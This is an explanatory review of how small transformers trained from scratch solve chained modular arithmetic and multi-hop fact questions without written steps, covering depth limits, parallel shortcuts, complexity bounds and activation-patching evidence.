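# Multi-step arithmetic without written steps: what transformers learn in controlled training

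## What does it mean to reason without writing the steps down?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time, and essentially all of those in use today use a design called the transformer. When such a model gets a problem that takes several steps, it can write the steps out before the answer, which is usually called chain of thought (CoT). It can also answer without writing any steps, and researchers call this implicit reasoning. Any steps that do occur then take place in the long lists of numbers that pass through the network while it runs, which Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call hidden activations in *Opening the Black Box*.

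People who oversee AI systems care whether a model writes its steps down because they can read a chain of thought but cannot easily read activations. Unwritten reasoning also poses a more basic scientific puzzle, since we cannot tell from a correct answer alone how the network reached it.

Take a problem that Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, use as an illustration:

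a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c?

Here a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that it uses only the numbers 0 to 22 and results wrap round like hours on a clock, so 20 + 5 is 2 and 3 − 8 is 18. A person would do the three sums in order. A network that answers 9 may have done the same, using each intermediate result to calculate the next. Or it may have combined the numbers directly, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which also gives 9 without using a or b.

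### One forward pass

The network first splits the problem into tokens, the units of text it works with. In Lin and colleagues' format, each equation with its comma takes six tokens, and the modulus keeps every number small enough to fit in one token. Each token then becomes a vector that combines a part representing the token itself with a part representing its position in the sequence. The vector is 768 numbers long in the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose design most of these studies borrow.

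The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. Attention moves information between positions. For every position, the network computes how well a "query" from that position matches a "key" from each position up to and including it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and brings over a weighted sum of what those positions hold. This is how the "a" in the second equation can pick up something from the first. The second block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block), works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there. If h is the vector at one position:

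h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors before it)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running total the residual stream, which every block reads from and writes to. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The network outputs either the token with the highest score or one drawn at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. One run through the network, from input to scores, is called a forward pass.

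Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If a twelve-layer network has the value 8 for the variable a only after its sixth layer, any step that uses the 8 must happen in the remaining six. The network therefore has twelve rounds of attention and MLP for all the steps that must happen in sequence before the first answer token. A wider network can do more in parallel within each round, but it has no more rounds.

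However, one layer is not the same as one step of arithmetic. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts much smaller operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and estimates how long a chain of them can run between one readable token and the next. For the smallest Gemma 3 model examined, with about a billion parameters, the upper bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 4,490 at the longest text the model accepts. This bound is far more than three sums require, but it barely grows as a problem gets longer, because length enters only through a logarithm. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure and finds that depth has grown slowly across openly available models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying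 that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

Writing steps down gets around the limit that a transformer's depth places on successive computations. Each written token brings another full pass through the layers. Once the model has written "a = 8", those tokens join the input, and the next pass begins at the bottom layer with the 8 already there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model answering directly can perform no more successive computations than its depth, and that T written steps raise this number to T. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) state the general result that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without.

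Results of this kind concern what a network can represent, meaning whether any setting of its weights would solve the problem. They do not show whether training will find such a setting, or whether the solution it does find will work on problems unlike the training data. For instance, Li and colleagues note that addition modulo a fixed number is easy to do in parallel, so the depth limit alone does not rule out answering even a long chain of such sums in one pass. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network does this.

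### Training with and without written steps

Two models can both answer 9 without writing anything else and still have had quite different training. Three regimes recur in the literature, and Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, compare all of them on a single family of tasks. For the running example they would look like this:

| Training regime | Training text | What the model writes when tested |
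|---|---|---|
| Written steps kept | The problem, then a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 | The steps and the answer |
| Direct training | The problem, then 9 | The answer only |
| Written steps used, then removed | At first the problem with all its steps; by the end, the problem, then 9 | The answer only |

Written steps in the training text can help a model even if it never writes them at test time. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) point out that written steps show the model a route to the answer during training and serve as a scratchpad at test time. Direct training, which omits the steps, provides neither. A model that starts with written steps and then loses them has no scratchpad, but it has still been shown the route. Deng and colleagues' method, stepwise internalization, removes the steps from the training text a few tokens at a time.

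The terms vary between studies. Deng and colleagues reserve "implicit chain of thought" for models that had written steps in training, and they label direct training "No CoT". Tsilivis and colleagues call direct training "end-to-end". Lin and colleagues use "implicit reasoning" for a network that never had written steps. Since "implicit reasoning" describes what happens at test time, it fits models trained with or without written steps, and readers have to check how each study trained its model.

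The length of the answer also matters. Lin and colleagues use single-token answers, so the model has to compute the whole answer in one pass. Deng and colleagues use multiplication. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408, written one digit per token with the units first. A model that skips the steps still gets another pass for each digit after the first, so only the first digit has to be computed in a single pass.

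### Premises in the prompt, facts in the weights

In the running example, the prompt contains everything specific to the problem. The network's weights have to supply only the rules of addition and subtraction modulo 23. Lin and colleagues put every possible one-step sum into the training data so that the network can learn these rules.

In a second line of work, the model has to recall the premises from training because the prompt leaves them out. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. A model that has learned both should be able to complete "Barack's wife is born in". This is a two-hop question because it takes two lookups. Michelle, whom the prompt does not mention, is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the first lookup to the second.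 The experiments use meaningless symbols instead of people. In one setting there are 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, so the network has to memorise 40,000 facts before it can combine any of them.

The two kinds of problem differ in where their premises are, and for a transformer this difference is considerable. The residual stream can carry information from the prompt to later layers. A fact in the weights is stored in a particular layer, and the network can retrieve it only when the computation passes through that layer. If the second lookup happens in a later layer, the fact it needs must be stored there too, and a copy in an earlier layer does not help. A result about chained sums therefore does not carry over to chained facts without further evidence, or the other way round. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, generalization came only long after the network had fitted its training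 data, a delay known as grokking.

### Why researchers train from scratch

Most of the evidence comes from small networks that start with random weights and train only on artificial problems. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Physics of Language Models* that the internet text used to train an existing model may well contain a given test problem, or the same problem with different numbers, so the model could answer correctly from memory. Collections written by people are also too small. GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, has about 7,500 for training. Ye and colleagues instead wrote a generator whose hard problems, at 21 operations each, follow at least 90 trillion different solution templates, far too many for a network of around 100 million parameters to memorise. To prevent overlap between training and test templates, they sorted the templates by a hash value from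 0 to 22, trained on those below 17 and tested on the rest. Their own models write out their steps, but Lin and colleagues reused much of the set-up, including the modulus, for models that do not.

Training and test problems can overlap even when no whole problem is repeated. If the training set contains "f = 1 + 2, s = 3 − f", a network could memorize the value of s. A test problem that starts with the same two calculations under different letters would then need one step fewer than it appears to. Lin and colleagues filter such problems out of the test set.

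Controlling the data also lets researchers change one property while holding the others fixed. Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of combined facts to single facts while keeping the number of entities fixed, then varied the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed. This control can also help researchers avoid misreading a failure. In early runs, Lin and colleagues gave each training template a single set of variable names, and the network failed on the same templates with different letters. This could easily have been mistaken for an inability to reason, but adding a second set of names fixed the problem.

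A drawback of controlled training is that the models studied differ from the systems people use. Ye and colleagues decline to say that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, and that caution seems right for all research of this kind. Such research can establish that a certain kind of network, given certain data, learns a certain procedure, but researchers have to test commercial models separately to find out what they do.

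All these studies report two sorts of test. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new problems drawn in the same way as the training problems. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses problems that differ from them in some stated way, which varies widely between studies. Lin and colleagues train on problems of one to five steps and test on six and seven. Ye and colleagues also test on longer problems, with up to 23 operations after training on at most 15. Wang and colleagues keep the length the same but ask questions that combine facts the network learned individually and never had to combine in training. Tsilivis and colleagues also keep the length the same, but skew the input numbers so that their total is no longer typical. A network could pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so a claim that it "generalizes out of distribution" means little unless we know which test it passed.

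### Looking inside the network

Researchers often cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model did three sums in order or used a rule that happened to give the right answer, so they also examine its hidden states, mainly with three tools.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to read some quantity from the hidden states. For example, one might collect the states at the end of the first equation over many problems and train a probe to predict a. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the information is present at that point, but the network may not use it. Ferrando and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the probe has learned the task itself. If a state holds 6 and 2 separately, a sufficiently flexible probe could add them on its own.

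The logit lens needs no extra training. It applies the network's own output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If the top token is 8, the hidden state contains the intermediate result in a form close to the network's output vocabulary. The method gives implausible readings in some models, so the absence of an 8 proves little. Like a probe, it also cannot show that later layers use the decoded result.

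Activation patching tests for use. It takes three runs. The clean run gets the original problem, with the answer 9. The corrupted run gets a slightly altered one, say with a = 7 + 2, where the answer is 10. The third run repeats the original problem but swaps in one hidden state, or a small block of them, from the corrupted run. Lin and colleagues measure the effect as

(clean logit − patched logit) / clean logit,

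where both logits belong to the correct answer of the original problem. If the score for 9 collapses, the output depends on the state that they replaced.

Researchers can also choose the altered problem to test what information the state holds. For example, a = 7 + 2, b = a − 4 uses different numbers from the original problem but still gives b = 5. If swapping the states at the end of the second equation between these two problems has little effect, but a swap that changes b has a large effect, those states probably hold the value of b rather than the numbers used to compute it. A small effect alone is harder to interpret, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the disruption.

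## How could a network with a fixed number of layers compute a chain of steps?

To interpret what probes and patching find inside a network, researchers need some idea of what it might be doing. Two versions of the running example help to separate the possibilities:

1. a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c?
2. a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b, c?

The first gives 9, as before. In the second, the equation for b subtracts the variable instead of the number, so the variable is the subtrahend. This makes b equal to 3 − 8 = −5, which is 18 modulo 23, and c is 4 + 18 = 22.

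### Four candidate procedures

The network might recall an answer it memorised in training. Recall takes little depth but a lot of storage. Ignoring the choice of letters, a three-step chain contains four numbers from 0 to 22 and can combine them in 18 patterns of addition and subtraction, which makes about 5 million problems. At five steps there are about 24 billion. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) note in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a network of fixed depth can always memorise the result of every input sequence, but only if it is exceptionally wide.

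A heuristic shortcut needs much less storage, but it gives the right answer only on inputs with some convenient property. The main example is number chaining, which adds and subtracts the numbers as written and ignores the variables. On the first problem it gives the correct answer, 9. On the second it gives 15 if the 3 counts as positive, or 9 if the minus sign attaches to the 3, and both are wrong.

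A network could compute the steps in order, working out a, using it to get b, and using b to get c. It could also use a parallel shortcut, which gives the right answer on every input but needs far fewer successive stages than the problem has steps. Tsilivis and colleagues say that a network that has learned to drop its written steps could do either, spreading a chain of T steps over roughly T layers or fitting it into a number of layers that grows only as log T.

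| Procedure | Answer to problem 1 | Answer to problem 2 | Successive stages for T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 9, if memorised | 22, if memorised | Fixed |
| Number chaining | 9 | 9 or 15 | Fixed |
| Parallel shortcut | 9 | 22 | Fixed, or about log₂ T |
| Stepwise computation | 9 | 22 | T |

The word "shortcut" has two senses in this literature. For Liu and colleagues, a shortcut is a network that reproduces the whole computation exactly, for every input sequence, with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of steps. Elsewhere in machine learning, and in the title of Lin and colleagues' paper, a shortcut is a rule that relies on a regularity in the training data and fails when that regularity disappears.

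Whether number chaining is a heuristic depends on the problems. If no equation subtracts a variable, number chaining always gives the right answer and counts as a parallel shortcut.

### Signs and offsets

Each step in these chains turns the current value x into

s·x + t (mod 23),

where the sign s is +1 or −1 and the offset t is a number. The step b = a − 3 has s = +1 and t = −3. The step b = 3 − a has s = −1 and t = 3. The first equation, a = 6 + 2, fits the same form if the chain starts from 6 and its first step adds 2.

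Suppose that the step (s₁, t₁) comes first and (s₂, t₂) second. Substituting one into the other gives

s₂(s₁x + t₁) + t₂ = (s₂s₁)x + (s₂t₁ + t₂).

The two steps together are therefore another step of the same kind, with sign s₂s₁ and offset s₂t₁ + t₂. Which neighbours merge first doesn't matter, as long as the steps stay in order, so a network can merge many pairs at once.

With a fourth equation, d = 1 − c, the second problem starts from 6 and has the steps (+1, 2), (−1, 3), (+1, 4) and (−1, 1). In the first round, the first two steps merge into (−1, 1) and the last two into (−1, −3). In the second round, those merge into (+1, −4), which turns 6 into 2. Working through the equations one by one gives 8, 18, 22 and finally the same answer, 2, but takes four stages instead of two. T steps need about log₂ T rounds of merging, so 1,000 steps need only ten. Each merge is also easy, because two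 signs and 23 offsets make only 46 possible steps, and a table of 46 × 46 = 2,116 entries covers every pair.

The merging procedure combines the last two steps before the value of a is available, and it never computes b or c. A probe could therefore fail to find b in a network that solves every problem correctly.

If every sign is +1, the offsets add up to the same total in any order. Swapping the last two steps of the first problem gives b = 4 + a = 12 and c = b − 3 = 9, the same answer as before. The second problem, written out in full, is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22. Swapping its last two steps gives b = 12 and c = 3 − 12 = −9, or 14. The order matters here because subtracting a variable flips the sign of everything computed before it.

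A network can use this to finish in fewer than log₂ T rounds. For each number, it counts how many later steps subtract a variable, and flips the number's sign if the count is odd. The counts depend only on the prompt, so the network can compute them all at once and then add up the signed numbers. That takes two stages however long the chain is. A transformer's attention cannot look ahead to later steps, but it can count the subtracted variables up to each position instead, and reverse the sign of the final sum if the total count is odd. In the second problem, the counts at 6, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the sum is 6 + 2 − 3 − 4 = 1. The total count is odd, so the answer is −1, which is again 22.

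The two-stage method starts from a known order of steps. When the prompt lists the equations in another order, as in experiments with shuffled premises, the network has to work out the order of calculation before it can assign the signs.

### Shallow solutions for other kinds of chain

Chained arithmetic is an example of a semiautomaton, which is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an input symbol. Here the states are the 23 possible values and the symbols are the 46 possible steps. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any semiautomaton for T steps with depth proportional to log T. Their construction turns each symbol into a list that gives the next state for every possible current state, then merges neighbouring lists in pairs, just as the signs and offsets merge. The list has one entry per state, so the network's width has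 to grow with the number of states.

For many semiautomata, the depth does not have to grow with T. The proof uses the 1965 Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks a semiautomaton into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks into primes. In solvable semiautomata, every part is either a counter that wraps round or a memory cell that an input can overwrite, and a single layer can simulate each part. The sign-and-offset steps belong to this class, since the sign is a counter modulo 2 and the offset is a counter modulo 23 that runs forwards or backwards depending on the sign.

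But the general guarantee is very loose. Its depth grows on the order of n² log n for n states, or about 2,400 layers for 23 states before any constant factor, and the bound on MLP width is far looser. Particular problems can have much smaller solutions. Besides the two-stage method for signed sums, Liu and colleagues give a two-layer solution for a "gridworld", where each input moves a marker left or right along a line unless it is already at the end. The network finds the last time the marker hit an end and counts moves only from there.

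These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether training would find them. They trained GPT-2-like networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 random inputs with the state labelled after each one. The networks saw at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the possibilities. On new sequences of the same kind, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every semiautomaton, but training was unstable and some runs got worse as they continued. The more complicated semiautomata needed more layers, as the theory suggests. In the gridworld, some attention heads picked out the ends of the line, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks follow their constructions in general.

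The networks did much worse on inputs unlike those in their training data. In the parity task, the network has to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A single layer can solve this by counting the 1s with attention and using the MLP to map the count to odd or even. The networks trained on sequences in which half the inputs were 1s on average, and their accuracy fell as the proportion in the test sequences moved away from a half. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suggest that the MLP had learned the correct mapping only for counts that appeared in training. If so, a partly learned parallel shortcut behaves like a heuristic one even though its method is sound, because the training data cover only some values of a quantity it has to compute along the way. A network that summed the numbers in an arithmetic chain before reducing modulo 23 would have the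 same weakness.

A recurrent network, which reads one input at a time and updates a stored state, kept perfect accuracy in these tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out its states while attending mainly to recent tokens. The recurrent network also performed better when the training data left out many of the intermediate labels. Direct training on chained sums is an extreme case, because it labels only the final value.

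### Chains that may need more depth

Some chains seem to have no fixed-depth solution. In one example, each step rearranges five objects, and the task is to find the final arrangement. These rearrangements form the group S₅, which is not solvable in the sense above. Pairwise merging still works, but it needs more rounds as the chain gets longer.

Researchers study the limits of a fixed number of layers by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that take any number of inputs and can output the majority value. In NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, though nobody has proved it. David Barrington showed in 1986 that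 composing rearrangements of five objects, which form the group S₅, is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width stays within TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such transformer can compose these rearrangements for sequences of every length, and Liu and colleagues extend this result to all non-solvable semiautomata.

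Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, apply the same reasoning to two school-mathematics tasks. One is evaluating an expression with brackets and the four basic operations, modulo a prime, and the other is solving a set of linear equations. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, they prove that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can do either task without written steps for problems of every size. They also show that a fixed-size model that writes out its steps can do both, using five layers for expressions and four for equations. Their arithmetic is harder than the chains in the running example, and the impossibility result does not apply to unbracketed additions and subtractions, which two stages can handle.

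Their experiments compared training on written steps with training only on answers, using these tasks and two others: finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list and the edit distance between two strings. Each training set had a million examples. Three-layer networks trained on written steps were almost perfect on all four tasks. Networks of three to five layers trained only on answers mostly scored below 60%, although extra depth usually helped. A network trained to write steps for expressions of up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

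These results do not confirm the theory as directly as Feng and colleagues believe. The theorem implies that any given network must fail on large enough problems. The expressions in the direct comparison had only four to six operations, and the theorem does not rule out a small network solving those. Failure there shows that training did not find a solution, either because none existed at that width and depth or because training missed it. The comparison also does not separate the two advantages of written steps, the extra labels in training and the extra passes at test time.

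Li and colleagues separated these advantages by adding a third condition, called "hint", in which a network learns to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions but never reads its own predictions back. This gives it the extra labels without the extra passes. On addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths, though written steps worked better on long inputs. On S₅, only written steps worked well, and accuracy without them mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Written steps also had a large advantage on two other tasks that researchers believe are inherently serial: squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime, and working out the output of a logic circuit.

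Liu and colleagues reached 99% on S₅ without written steps, and depth probably explains much of the difference from these results. Their networks had up to 16 layers, and merging 100 rearrangements in pairs takes only seven rounds. They also reported the best of 20 runs. The theorem rules out one fixed depth for all lengths, so it doesn't prevent a 16-layer network from succeeding at length 100.

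Li and colleagues show by construction why written steps help. A model can use each written token to record the output of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the MLP computes the output. T written steps can therefore simulate a circuit with T gates, however deep it is. They also prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly cannot even compute parity on long enough inputs if the precision of its numbers stays fixed as inputs get longer. The same goes for long signed sums modulo 23, so the two-stage method needs numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the chain, though this hardly matters for chains of five or six steps.

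The impossibility results for S₅ and for Feng and colleagues' tasks, however, all assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although other long-standing questions in complexity theory have been settled this autumn. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes two of them on Computational Complexity, a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) covers OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about how long the logic problem 3-SAT takes to solve, and *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covers Anthropic's proof that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute a polynomial called the permanent. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. The first does show the risk of relying on an unproven conjecture, because many hardness results assumed the one it disproved. If TC⁰ did equal NC¹, the proofs of impossibility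 would fail, but the shallow solutions and the constructions with written steps would be unaffected.

### A depth bound for chained facts

Results based on TC⁰ and NC¹ do not say how quickly depth has to grow. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, derive a rate for questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", where the facts are in the network's weights and each relation is one hop. For k hops, their bound is

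L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where L is the number of layers, p the number of bits in each internal number, d the width of the vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof imagines two people sharing the work:

1. Alice knows the relations and Bob knows the entity, Jennifer. The relations come first in the question and attention only looks back, so Alice can run the network on her part without hearing from Bob.
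2. Bob runs it on the last four tokens: the entity, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon. At each of these tokens, every head in every layer needs a weighted sum of Alice's vectors. If the weights do not depend on the entity, Alice can work out all the sums in advance.
3. She sends Bob 4HL vectors of pd bits each, or 4LpdH bits in total. Bob can now find the answer for any entity at all, so the message must identify the whole function that the k relations make together.
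4. A message of that length can distinguish at most 2 to the power 4LpdH functions. If k relations can make more functions than this, the network is too small.

To complete the proof, Yao and colleagues choose two relations that can be combined into enough different functions. One moves every entity one place round a circle. The other moves the entity at a particular place into a "sink", where it stays, and leaves the rest alone. We can tell from the entities in the sink when the second relation was applied, so different sequences produce different functions. There are at least 1.5 to the power k of these functions, as long as k is at most the number of entities minus two. Identifying one of them therefore takes more than k/2 bits, which gives the bound.

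The bound is a worst case, since other sets of relations may have solutions with few layers. It also depends on the second step's assumption that attention ignores the entity in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way for entity-dependent attention to help, but they leave open whether the proof needs it. An earlier bound by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu avoids the assumption but applies to a more complicated task in which each function takes two arguments.

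For networks of realistic size, the bound requires very few layers. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and H is 12. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound does not require a second layer until a question has more than a million hops. It supports the claim that, with everything else fixed, depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops, but it cannot explain why a network would need more layers for four hops than for two.

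The bound is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' logarithmic-depth solution. Their network has to be wide enough to list a destination for every entity, and at that width the bound requires at most one layer. Both results depend on how much information it takes to describe several steps merged into one. The description may need 500 destinations for arbitrary facts about 500 entities, but a chain of additions and subtractions modulo 23 reduces to one of 46 sign-and-offset pairs, which fits in six bits however long the chain is.

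## Does a model compute step by step when the premises come in order?

A twelve-layer network has enough depth to work through five sums one at a time, but it could also merge some of them in parallel. Lin and colleagues examined which method a network learns in the simplest case, where the equations always appear in the order of calculation. Their network solved the problems almost perfectly, and most of the evidence from its internals suggests that it computes step by step, though in a way that never requires keeping track of variables.

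### Training on ordered problems

The network is a standard 12-layer GPT-2, except that Lin and colleagues replaced its position embeddings with rotary embeddings. GPT-2 normally learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and these vectors are of little use at positions beyond the training length. Rotary embeddings instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. Lin and colleagues hoped this would help the network with problems longer than those in training.

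The training set has 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, plus every possible one-step sum. A template fixes the numbers and operators but leaves the letters open. Each one appears with two random sets of letters, because a single set had proved too few, which makes about 202,000 problems in total. In every step after the first, the operator is equally likely to be addition or subtraction, and the variable is equally likely to come before or after it. A quarter of these steps therefore subtract a variable.

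These proportions make two of the four candidate procedures very unlikely to succeed. The five-step templates cover about one in a million of the possible five-step problems, so recall would almost never work. Number chaining would be reliable only on the roughly 32% of five-step problems that never subtract a variable.

The test filter, which removes problems whose opening calculations also appear in training, keeps the network from looking up a stored intermediate value. But the network could still learn what two neighbouring steps do together and merge them. By the earlier sign-and-offset arithmetic, there are only 2,116 such pairs, and the training templates contain about 70 examples of each on average.

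The network reached 100% accuracy on new problems of one to five steps. It scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, although it had never trained on either length. Guessing would give about 4%. On the seven-step problems, accuracy varied only slightly with how many equations subtract a variable, whereas number chaining would become much less accurate with more of these equations.

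### Following a value through the layers

To find out how the network gets these answers, Lin and colleagues used activation patching on 100 problems. They changed the first number in each problem and measured the patching effect, the fraction of the original answer's score that disappears after patching. If the score falls from 20 to 5, for example, the effect is 0.75. This measure still works when the original and altered problems have the same answer, as they do in one comparison below. Two other measures gave similar results.

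Swapping a single hidden state barely changed the output. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network carries the same information along several routes, so they swapped blocks covering two neighbouring tokens in two neighbouring layers. These swaps had large effects mainly at the ends of equations. In the lower layers, the output depended on the end of the first equation, and in progressively higher layers it depended on the end of the second, then the third, and so on. Changing the first operator instead of the first number gave the same pattern.

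The diagonal shows where information travels but not what it consists of. The network might be passing along the value of each variable, or it might be collecting all the numbers and operators to combine at the end. To separate these possibilities, Lin and colleagues compared altered problems that change the value of an intermediate variable with others that preserve it:

| Version | Equations | d | c |
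|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d | 15 | 16 |
| Same d | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, c = 1 + d | 15 | 16 |
| Different d | a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, c = 1 + d | 9 | 10 |

The effect faded between the second and third steps when d stayed the same but remained strong when d changed. The network therefore seems to carry the value of d past that point rather than the numbers used to compute it.

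This evidence is stronger than a probe could give. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to report one digit of a number in a given base. Linear probes could read the intermediate quantities of the usual formula from its hidden states. That made a staged calculation plausible, but it did not establish that the network used those quantities to compute the answer.

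A third experiment restricted how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes six tokens, so a window of six (a token and the five before it) just excludes the end of the previous equation. With this window, accuracy on five-step problems collapsed. It recovered rapidly once the window included the previous step's result.

The narrow window blocks the route that the network learned, from the end of one equation to the end of the next. Distance alone doesn't explain the collapse, because information could still move five places per layer, or 60 places over twelve layers, and a five-step problem is only a little over 30 tokens long. The recovery is even more informative, because a procedure that merges steps in pairs should need a much wider window to make the longer jumps in its later rounds, across two equations and then four.

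Lin and colleagues also patched the attention and MLP blocks separately. The MLPs mattered most in the early and final layers, and attention in the middle ones. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the early MLPs strengthen the features of the numbers and operators, attention passes intermediate results from step to step, and the last MLPs raise the score of the correct answer. This does not establish which blocks do the additions and subtractions.

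### Computing in order without tracking variables

In ordered problems, the variable in each equation is always the result of the equation before it, so the network can ignore the letters. It needs the previous result, the new number, the operator and the side on which the variable appears, but it doesn't need to identify which earlier equation defined "d". Lin and colleagues make this point and call the fixed layout a pattern that the network exploits. The network's ability to handle new letters isn't evidence that it tracks variables, since a network that ignores letters could handle new ones too. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises, which makes tracking necessary, accuracy on five-step problems fell to around 40%.

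Small transformers can learn to look up a variable's value. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer network with one attention head per layer and a single MLP, trained on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?, modulo 59. The relevant assignment can be anywhere in the list, so the network can't find it by position alone. It has to look up values and add them, but each problem has only one sum, with up to two variables, so the network never has to use the result of one equation in another.

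The ordered experiment also does not rule out a partly parallel procedure. All of its patches alter the first two steps, so they trace a value moving forward from the start of the chain. The network might be combining later steps before that value arrives. If the third and fourth equations add 1 and 4, for example, the state at the end of the fourth could already represent "add 5". One could test this by changing the two numbers to 2 and 3, which alters the intermediate variable but not their combined effect. Lin and colleagues report no such test.

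The success on longer problems is hard to explain if the network is strictly stepwise. Each layer has its own weights, and training stopped at five steps, so the layers that perform a sixth or seventh step would not have been trained to do so. Perhaps several layers learned the same operation, which would fit with single-state patches having so little effect. Or perhaps the network sometimes handles two steps together. The high accuracy on six steps is compatible with either explanation.

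Transformers learn to merge steps on some closely related tasks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow a series of rearrangements of a few objects, predicting the order after each one. They first predicted what a probe would detect under different procedures. With eight rearrangements, a network working step by step should have computed about three of the eight states after three layers, while a network that doubles the length of its merged stretches at each layer should have computed all eight. They consistently found the doubling pattern in their models and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used merging to find the rest.

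Several differences might explain the contrast with the arithmetic network. The models in the rearrangement study received a label after every step, and each step was a single token. Depth may matter too. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers chains of lookups in the prompt, such as 1 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 3. It calculates that, when a chain is listed in order, L attention layers can cover 2^(L − 1) − 1 steps by merging neighbouring links. A three-layer network trained for the study reached its predicted limit when it was wide enough. By the same formula, twelve layers could cover 2,047 steps. A network with twelve layers and only five sums can compute them without merging steps, so its stepwise behaviour is weak evidence of what a network would learn with more sums or fewer layers.

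*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on another kind of chain. It trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to multiply together 8 to 128 elements of a group, such as the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, and that length was greater for networks with more layers. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on ordered sums, with many more equations than layers. To succeed at it, a network would have to do more than one step per layer.

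### Mental arithmetic with branches

The ordered experiment does not seem to have an exact replication, but several groups have used a harder arithmetic task called Mano, also with no written steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes Ye and colleagues' work, introduced it to compare network designs. Mano uses addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23, with each operator written before the two things it combines. For example,

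\+ × 3 4 − 9 2

means (3 × 4) + (9 − 2), which is 19. A problem has up to 10, 13 or 16 operations, depending on the dataset, and the answer is a single token. There are no variables to look up, but the network has to work out which numbers belong to which operator.

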